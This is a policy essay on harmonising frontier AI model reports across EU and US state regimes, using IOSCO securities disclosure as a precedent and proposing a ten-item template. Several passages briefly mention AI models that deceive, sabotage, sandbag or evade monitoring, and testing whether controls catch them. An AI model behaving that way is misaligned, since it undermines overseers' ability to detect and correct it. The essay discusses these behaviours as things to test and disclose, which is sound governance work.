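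The guide by Delaney and colleagues describes all three regimes as requiring reports on internal use, which overstates what the Code requires. The Code requires developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but the full model report is due only by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office would not necessarily have received one during the six weeks in the Mythos Preview example. If a company used a model internally and never released it, the report might never be due.

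The Code gives the AI Office some information about future internal work. A model report must describe in general terms how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. This forecast is useful, but it covers a released model and can't replace a report on an internal model already in use.

The other difference is the baseline for judging risk. The guide allows comparison with publicly available AI systems. New York's definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangerous information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer might argue that its internal model gives no more help with a weapon than a rival's public model. That argument could support a safety case under the guide, but it would not by itself take the risk outside New York's law. The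 developer should also compare its model with textbooks, websites and other sources that don't rely on AI.

### How Anthropic's reporting compares

Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, two months before the guide. Delaney and colleagues do not check it item by item, but they cite parts that correspond to their structure.

Anthropic reportedly trained some models to be untrustworthy, including open saboteurs and deceptive models, and tested whether its monitoring and controls detected them. The guide recommends using the same test as evidence about opportunity. The test is stronger evidence than a description of the controls because it can show that they fail.

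Anthropic acknowledged that it could not yet defend against "sophisticated insiders" and excluded them from ASL-3, a security level in its safety framework. The guide recommends security tests that include insiders working with a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic could not have argued that its controls made such an attack unlikely to succeed, so its safety case would have to rely more on evidence that staff lack the motive, such as careful vetting, or on evidence that its internal models add little to what an insider could do with public ones. The second argument would be harder to make for a model with Mythos Preview's abilities.

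Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour review before internal use that included checking whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests. A separate risk update reports that Anthropic had accidentally trained the model in a way that affected its written reasoning, and that the company was unsure how much this had changed the model's reasoning in general. The guide's section on covert capabilities calls for this kind of disclosure.

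Anthropic already publishes some of the evidence that the guide recommends, but a regulator would have to assemble it from at least three documents. A common report would put it in one place and make any missing items easier to notice. The guide's citations are not enough to determine how much is missing, including whether Anthropic has disclosed how many employees can access its model weights, a number that the guide would put in the confidential annex.

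### What an unofficial template can do

A developer can adopt the guide without waiting for governments to negotiate. It could send the same core report to California, New York and the AI Office, adding the European samples and anything else a particular law requires. The state laws require only a summary, but they don't prevent a developer from sending more.

However, no regulator has to accept the result. The state provisions on system cards apply only to the public reports, not to internal-use summaries. A developer that followed the guide closely could still be asked whether it had met its legal duty.

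The guide could gain some legal weight indirectly. Both states require large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks. If most leading developers adopted the guide, a developer that ignored it might have to explain why. Delaney and colleagues also encourage regulators and industry groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum, to turn their work into standard templates.

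Developers have reasons to report less. A full safety case takes more work than a summary, although the guide lets them reuse recent tests and omit evidence irrelevant to their situation. A full case also contains more claims that a regulator could later challenge. The states' good-faith defence should protect an honest and careful developer, but its lawyers may still prefer the summary.

The freedom to omit evidence also makes reports harder to compare. To measure how much its models contribute to research, one company might calculate the share of programming tasks they complete, while another might survey its staff. The guide allows both. Regulators would learn more about each company than from a short summary, but might still be unable to tell which one relied more on AI.

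*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), another proposal from the same month, groups the information differently, under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and leaves standard templates to future work. The two lists overlap, and neither arrangement is obviously better. But if each developer chose the proposal it preferred, regulators would again receive reports that they could not easily compare. IOSCO's members avoided this problem by negotiating a single list.

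The second proposal also suggests that developers could publish redacted versions of their confidential quarterly reports. This would save work and let outside researchers look for weak arguments, but they would still struggle to check the facts. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that a report is hard to confirm without access to the internal models and the systems around them. Delaney and colleagues warn that their framework depends on regulators' ability to assess what developers submit. An agency without technical staff might receive a detailed safety case every three months and still be unable to tell whether it was true.

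## What a jointly agreed AI model report would need

Governments could negotiate the contents of a model report themselves, as IOSCO's members did for share offerings, instead of relying on an unofficial guide. They could learn from six earlier attempts, two in securities regulation and four in AI.

| Text | Who drafted it | Is it binding? | What it leaves out | Who reviews the documents | How it changes | Who uses it |
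|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOSCO standards (1998) | Securities regulators and stock exchanges | No | Accounting rules, debt, reports after listing | Each host regulator | IOSCO has not revised it | Companies listing abroad, where the host country accepts it |
| Form 20-F (1999) | The SEC, from IOSCO's text | Yes | Recognition of other regulators' reviews | The SEC | The SEC amends it alone | Foreign private issuers |
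| Safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice (2025) | Expert working groups | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding | A fixed set of tests, a full public report | The AI Office | The EU changes it separately from the states | Most leading Western developers, but not Meta |
| State laws (2025–26) | The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois | Yes | A common measure of danger, and manipulation as a risk | Nobody before release, though a state can sue later | Each state changes its own | Frontier developers, mainly the large ones |
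| Hiroshima questionnaire (2025) | The OECD, for the G7 | No | Test results for individual models | OECD staff, for completeness only | The OECD revised it in 2026 | 44 organisations by the end of November 2026 |
| Internal-use guide (2026) | Researchers at a policy institute | No | Reports to the public | Any regulator that receives a report | It has no procedure for changes | Any developer that chooses to |

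The securities regulators who agreed on the common wording could also make it binding in their own countries. None of the AI texts has both common wording and legal force. The Hiroshima questionnaire and the internal-use guide are common texts, but no regulator has to accept them, and nobody keeps the binding state laws aligned.

On revisions, the OECD is the better model, because it has already updated its questionnaire once.

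### IOSCO's method in six steps

IOSCO's members and the SEC took six steps that AI regulators could repeat, though IOSCO did not present its work as a general method.

1. Compare the existing rules. IOSCO's members surveyed their national requirements for years before they settled on a text. For AI, Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* compared eight frameworks in 2024, including the EU's AI Act and the Hiroshima code of conduct. The organisation, a non-profit that works with companies, academics and civil society groups, found that most frameworks called for documentation but gave little detail on its form or contents. The three state laws and the European Code came later, so regulators would have to repeat the exercise with the exact wording of each.
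2. Agree on a core. IOSCO's members aimed high, so that strict regulators would have fewer reasons to add requirements. For AI, this would mean European depth on the risks that every participating government recognises.
3. List the national additions openly. IOSCO's Part II covered only some countries, so companies still had to search for other requirements. An AI list should be complete, and governments should agree to enter an addition on it before enforcing it.
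4. Enact the wording unchanged. The SEC kept most of IOSCO's sentences and put American instructions below them. A developer could then see at once which words were common and which were local.
5. Keep national review. Each authority would read and question the report under its own law, and none would have to rely on another's judgement.
6. Allow a long transition. The SEC left a year between adopting the new form and bringing it into force. AI developers release models far more often than companies first list their shares abroad, so a year should be enough for them too.

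The fourth step is harder because the EU and the three states already have binding rules, but the SEC also had an older form to replace. The EU and the states could start without new laws. The states already accept system cards, so a developer could comply by publishing the common text as a system card, provided it included everything the state requires.

### An illustrative template

The template below illustrates what these steps might produce, and no government has proposed it. For every item, the developer would also state what kind of information it removed from the public version and why.

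| Core item | In the public report | In a confidential annex for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer and model | The model's name and release date, the developer's website and contacts, and the main changes from its previous model | Nothing |
| 2. Uses and limits | Intended uses, restrictions, languages, types of output and known weaknesses | Nothing |
| 3. General capabilities | Results on standard tests, and the tools the model can use | Abilities the developer has withheld from the public version |
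| 4. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The tests, the scores, the developer's danger threshold and its conclusion | Questions, prompts and sample answers |
| 5. Cyberattacks | The same information as in Item 4 | Sample attacks, and software flaws the model found that nobody has fixed |
| 6. Loss of control | Results of tests for deception, sabotage and attempts to avoid monitoring | How the monitoring works |
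| 7. Test conditions | The version tested, the safeguards in place, the number of questions and attempts, and signs that the model recognised a test | Full instructions for running and scoring the tests |
| 8. Outside evaluation | Who tested the model, for how long and with what access, and where they disagreed with the developer | The evaluators' full reports |
| 9. Safeguards and security | The main protections, and the results of attempts to defeat them | Weaknesses that remain |
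| 10. Decision to release | Why the developer considers the risks acceptable, the best evidence against this view, and what would change it | Supporting evidence that is too sensitive to publish |

The national additions would be short:

- The European Union would add harmful manipulation, the model's architecture and training data, its system prompt and guiding principles, random samples from its tests, and the developer's plans for improving the model over the next six months.
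- Illinois would add machine-readable versions of the risk summaries.
- California and New York would need no additions, because the core contains everything they now require in a transparency report.

Item 10 would be the biggest change for the states, because at present only the EU requires a developer to explain why it considers the risks acceptable. A reader who sees the test scores without this explanation can't tell whether the developer followed its own rules or made an exception.

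European negotiators would probably also want manipulation in the core. But the state laws don't treat it as a catastrophic risk, and insisting on it could prevent an agreement on everything else. It could still be added in a later version, as IOSCO eventually did with market risk.

Under the template, each government decides which models need a report. Partnership on AI urged governments to agree on this early, and a common threshold would produce more comparable reports. But governments can adopt a common form before they agree on a threshold, and a developer would use it wherever the law covered its model.

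Safety frameworks, incident reports, summaries of internal use and the Illinois audit would remain separate from the model report, because they have their own timetables and including them would make the report harder to agree on and slower to write.

### Five objections

#### AI tests have no equivalent of accounting rules

The IOSCO standards set no accounting rules, but host countries could apply their own. Nobody has comparable rules for measuring whether a model is dangerous. Partnership on AI called the lack of consensus on managing AI risks "a significant challenge" to making documentation requirements compatible.

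Suppose a model from Larkfield, the fictional developer from earlier, answers 80 of 200 virology questions correctly (40 per cent) and a rival's model answers 90 (45 per cent). With so few questions, chance could move either score by about 7 percentage points in either direction, so the gap is weak evidence that the rival's model knows more. It would be even weaker evidence if the two companies chose different questions, or if only one let its model search the internet.

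Item 7 would let readers see this problem, though a common form would not solve it. The item would show how many questions each company asked and under what conditions, which a summary for the states may not include.

Regulators could later go further and borrow the idea of the reconciliation, with each developer keeping its own tests but also running one common test for each major risk. A public institute would have to write the questions and keep them secret, because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers. The institute would also have to replace each test once most models scored close to the maximum. This would take years to set up. The common form would be useful in the meantime, but it would not support a ranking of models by danger, and governments should not present it as one.

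#### Too few companies would use it

In 1999 the SEC expected 1,007 filings a year on Form 20-F. In May 2026 Epoch AI tracked about 18 models above the European threshold. If a common text saved 200 hours per document, it would save the companies filing Form 20-F about 200,000 hours a year, but it would save AI developers only about 3,600 hours across all 18 models, a trivial amount for companies that spend billions on computing.

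The objection is right about the savings. Larkfield would also still have to produce most of its other documents, and the three states already accept a single system card. A government that wanted only to reduce paperwork would do better to work on something else.

The better reason for a common report is that it would help readers. One model may be on sale in most of the world, including many countries with no AI reporting law and few officials who could assess it. With a common report, those officials could compare several developers' public answers without learning how each developer arranges its system cards. The small number of developers also helps in some ways, because regulators could ask all of them to test a draft and could read every finished report in full. The SEC would probably have needed a large staff to do the same for a thousand companies.

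The savings from a common template would increase if more countries passed their own laws. Agreeing on the wording would be easier before ten more legislatures write different versions.

#### The text would soon be out of date

IOSCO endorsed its standards nine years after the study that led to them. If a common template for AI model reports took as long, it would describe models that nobody used any more. Even a template agreed quickly would become outdated, as the OECD's first questionnaire did.

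It would help to separate the parts that go out of date slowly from those that go out of date quickly. The ten items could stay the same for several years, since regulators will probably still want to know about cyberattacks and outside evaluation. Details such as which tests count as standard would go in a separate schedule, which regulators would revise on a fixed date each year. If a government needed to ask about a new risk at once, it could make the question a national addition, and the others would decide at the next revision whether to move it into the core.

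The legal side is harder. If a law required developers to follow the latest edition of the schedule, an international group could change domestic law without a vote, which many legislatures would refuse to allow. If the law instead named a particular edition, the legislature would have to amend it every year, and developers would face two versions if one legislature fell behind. New York could avoid both problems by having its office adopt each edition by regulation. Other governments might first have to give an agency similar powers, and without them the annual revision would probably fail.

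#### Some answers are too dangerous to publish

A detailed account of how a model helped a tester design a pathogen could help someone else design one, and a list of the ways testers defeated a model's safeguards could help others defeat them. Companies also leave secrets out of share prospectuses, but publishing a secret there by mistake usually harms only the company and its investors.

All four AI regimes already allow for this, and the template's confidential annex follows the European approach of giving the regulator more information than the public.

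But the states have no right to receive such an annex, because their confidential channels for risk summaries cover only internal use. Each state would have to extend its channel to model reports and pay for staff who understood them. Until then, it would get only the public part.

Countries would also have to decide whether to share annexes with one another. The safest rule is not to share them, and to have each developer send its annex directly to the authorities entitled to it, as companies did with their share documents. A country with no such authority would have to rely on the public version. Developers would also be tempted to move embarrassing facts into the annex. Regulators who hold both versions could check for this, but only if they were willing to challenge redactions that protect nothing but the company's reputation.

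#### No large jurisdiction is ready to go first

The SEC adopted the IOSCO items early to encourage others, but the US federal government will probably not do the same for AI reports. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). In November he again opposed global rules at a summit in Shenzhen (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

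The European Union is a better candidate, because it already requires the most detailed model report and can impose the largest fines.

However, the SEC adopted a text that it had negotiated with others. The EU wrote the Code for its own law, and other governments may see little reason to copy a document they had no part in revising. To do what the SEC did, the EU would have to renegotiate the list of contents and accept changes it did not choose. It might do so if California and New York offered to adopt the result, since most of the leading developers are American. Neither side has publicly made such an offer.

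### What governments and companies signed in late 2026

Between September and November 2026, governments and developers announced four initiatives on frontier AI. None is known to include a common model report, although the Paris call comes close.

| Initiative | Governments | Companies | Closest thing to a common report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for control of frontier AI, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Union, with nine more countries later | None | Shared reporting of serious incidents |
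| US–China dialogue, 25–26 September | The United States and China | None | A channel for communicating about AI incidents |
| White House commitment, 29 September | The United States | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Regular meetings on safety standards |
| Paris call, 9 November | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway | Ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | Test results in a standard format |

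#### The September call

The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway started the September call. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and South Africa among the original signatories. The signatories wanted developers to test models before release and give outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also urged governments to coordinate common standards and explore creating an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance.

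The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call by 22 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Their absence would matter less for a model report than for a treaty, because the European Union did sign and already has a law that applies to American and Chinese developers that sell there.

The leaders met again online on 28 October. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot programme for sharing reports of AI incidents, including near misses, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. Incident reports are shorter than model reports, and the EU and the three states already require them. The pilot would be a useful test, because governments that could not agree on a form of two or three pages would have little hope of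 agreeing on a model report of ten chapters.

#### The Paris call

President Macron brought together about fifty participants, including the US Treasury secretary, in Paris and online. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of model evaluations in standardised formats and to collect them in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reports that the signatories will also develop and follow common technical standards.

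A standard format for test results would cover much of Items 3 to 7 in the illustrative template, but readers would still need the developer's reasons for releasing the model. The repository also would not help Larkfield comply with any law unless a regulator agreed to accept its entries.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Accounts differ on Japan. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan as an early supporter, but the Canadian prime minister's list, reproduced in Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), does not include it. Japan's prime minister said after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

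The call is voluntary, and the French communiqué set no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the call's contents but that it would never work without regulators following up. The history of the IOSCO standards partly supports his view, since they had the most effect where regulators turned them into law. But if IOSCO had waited for a binding agreement, the SEC would have had no standards to adopt.

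#### The White House commitment

President Trump and executives from six companies signed a two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of this. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the text.

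Under these arrangements, the auditors and evaluators report to the board committee. In the quoted text, the companies do not promise to publish the findings or send them to a regulator, so they could keep every promise without giving outsiders anything to compare.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out that the commitment adds no regulatory requirements, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the United States as keeping to self-regulation. But the companies agreed to meet regularly on safety standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law. Google, Meta and xAI, which did not join the Paris call, will attend these meetings. If the group agreed on how to report test results, regulators could adopt its format, but they should not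 let the companies alone decide what to disclose.

#### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments agreed in September to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for incidents. They used different names for the technology, with the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked whether the text defined an "incident". Negotiating detailed wording for ten items would be much harder.

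Before the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails". That report needs confirmation, because The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes only a pledge of greater cooperation, with no major breakthrough. The dialogue might help each government understand the other's tests, but it is not a realistic place to draft a common report.

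### Who could convene the work

As of late November 2026, no government was known to be drafting a common model report. Several bodies could organise the work, but none has everything it would need.

The OECD has the most relevant experience, because it already maintains a common questionnaire. But it would have to start asking how particular models performed, and Chinese developers appear to be ineligible to file.

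For the technical parts, especially Items 3 to 7, governments could use the expertise of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the Paris signatories also want to build on. However, the network can't make anyone adopt the result.

Canada and other G7 countries have discussed a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The board had not yet launched in September. It would be more ambitious than a common report and would probably take longer to create.

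Britain wants AI to be central to its G20 presidency in 2027. Its renewed partnership with Canada also includes work on compatible security standards "to enable recognition" of good practices, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a text agreed there would have wide political support. But a text that both could endorse might contain very little about what developers must disclose.

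In the summer of 2026, the heads of three leading developers, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, each proposed independent testing before release and a single standards body under American leadership (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). Such a body could impose one format on most of the industry, but it would depend on a federal government that currently prefers self-regulation.

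IOSCO's experience suggests that the people who will enforce the rules should write the text. A small working group could include the AI Office and officials from California, New York and Illinois. The OECD could organise the meetings, and the measurement network could advise on tests. Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore could take part before they have laws of their own. Developers and outside researchers should see a draft before the group settles the wording, to avoid repeating what happened with the IOSCO standards, when the SEC asked the American public for comments only after IOSCO had finished.

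Under the US Constitution, a state needs the consent of Congress to make an agreement with a foreign power. A nonbinding text that each state later chose to enact would probably avoid this problem, much as IOSCO's resolution left its members free to act or not. The federal government might still object, since it already has a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The group could reduce this risk by inviting federal officials to take part and by starting with the items that all three state laws already require.
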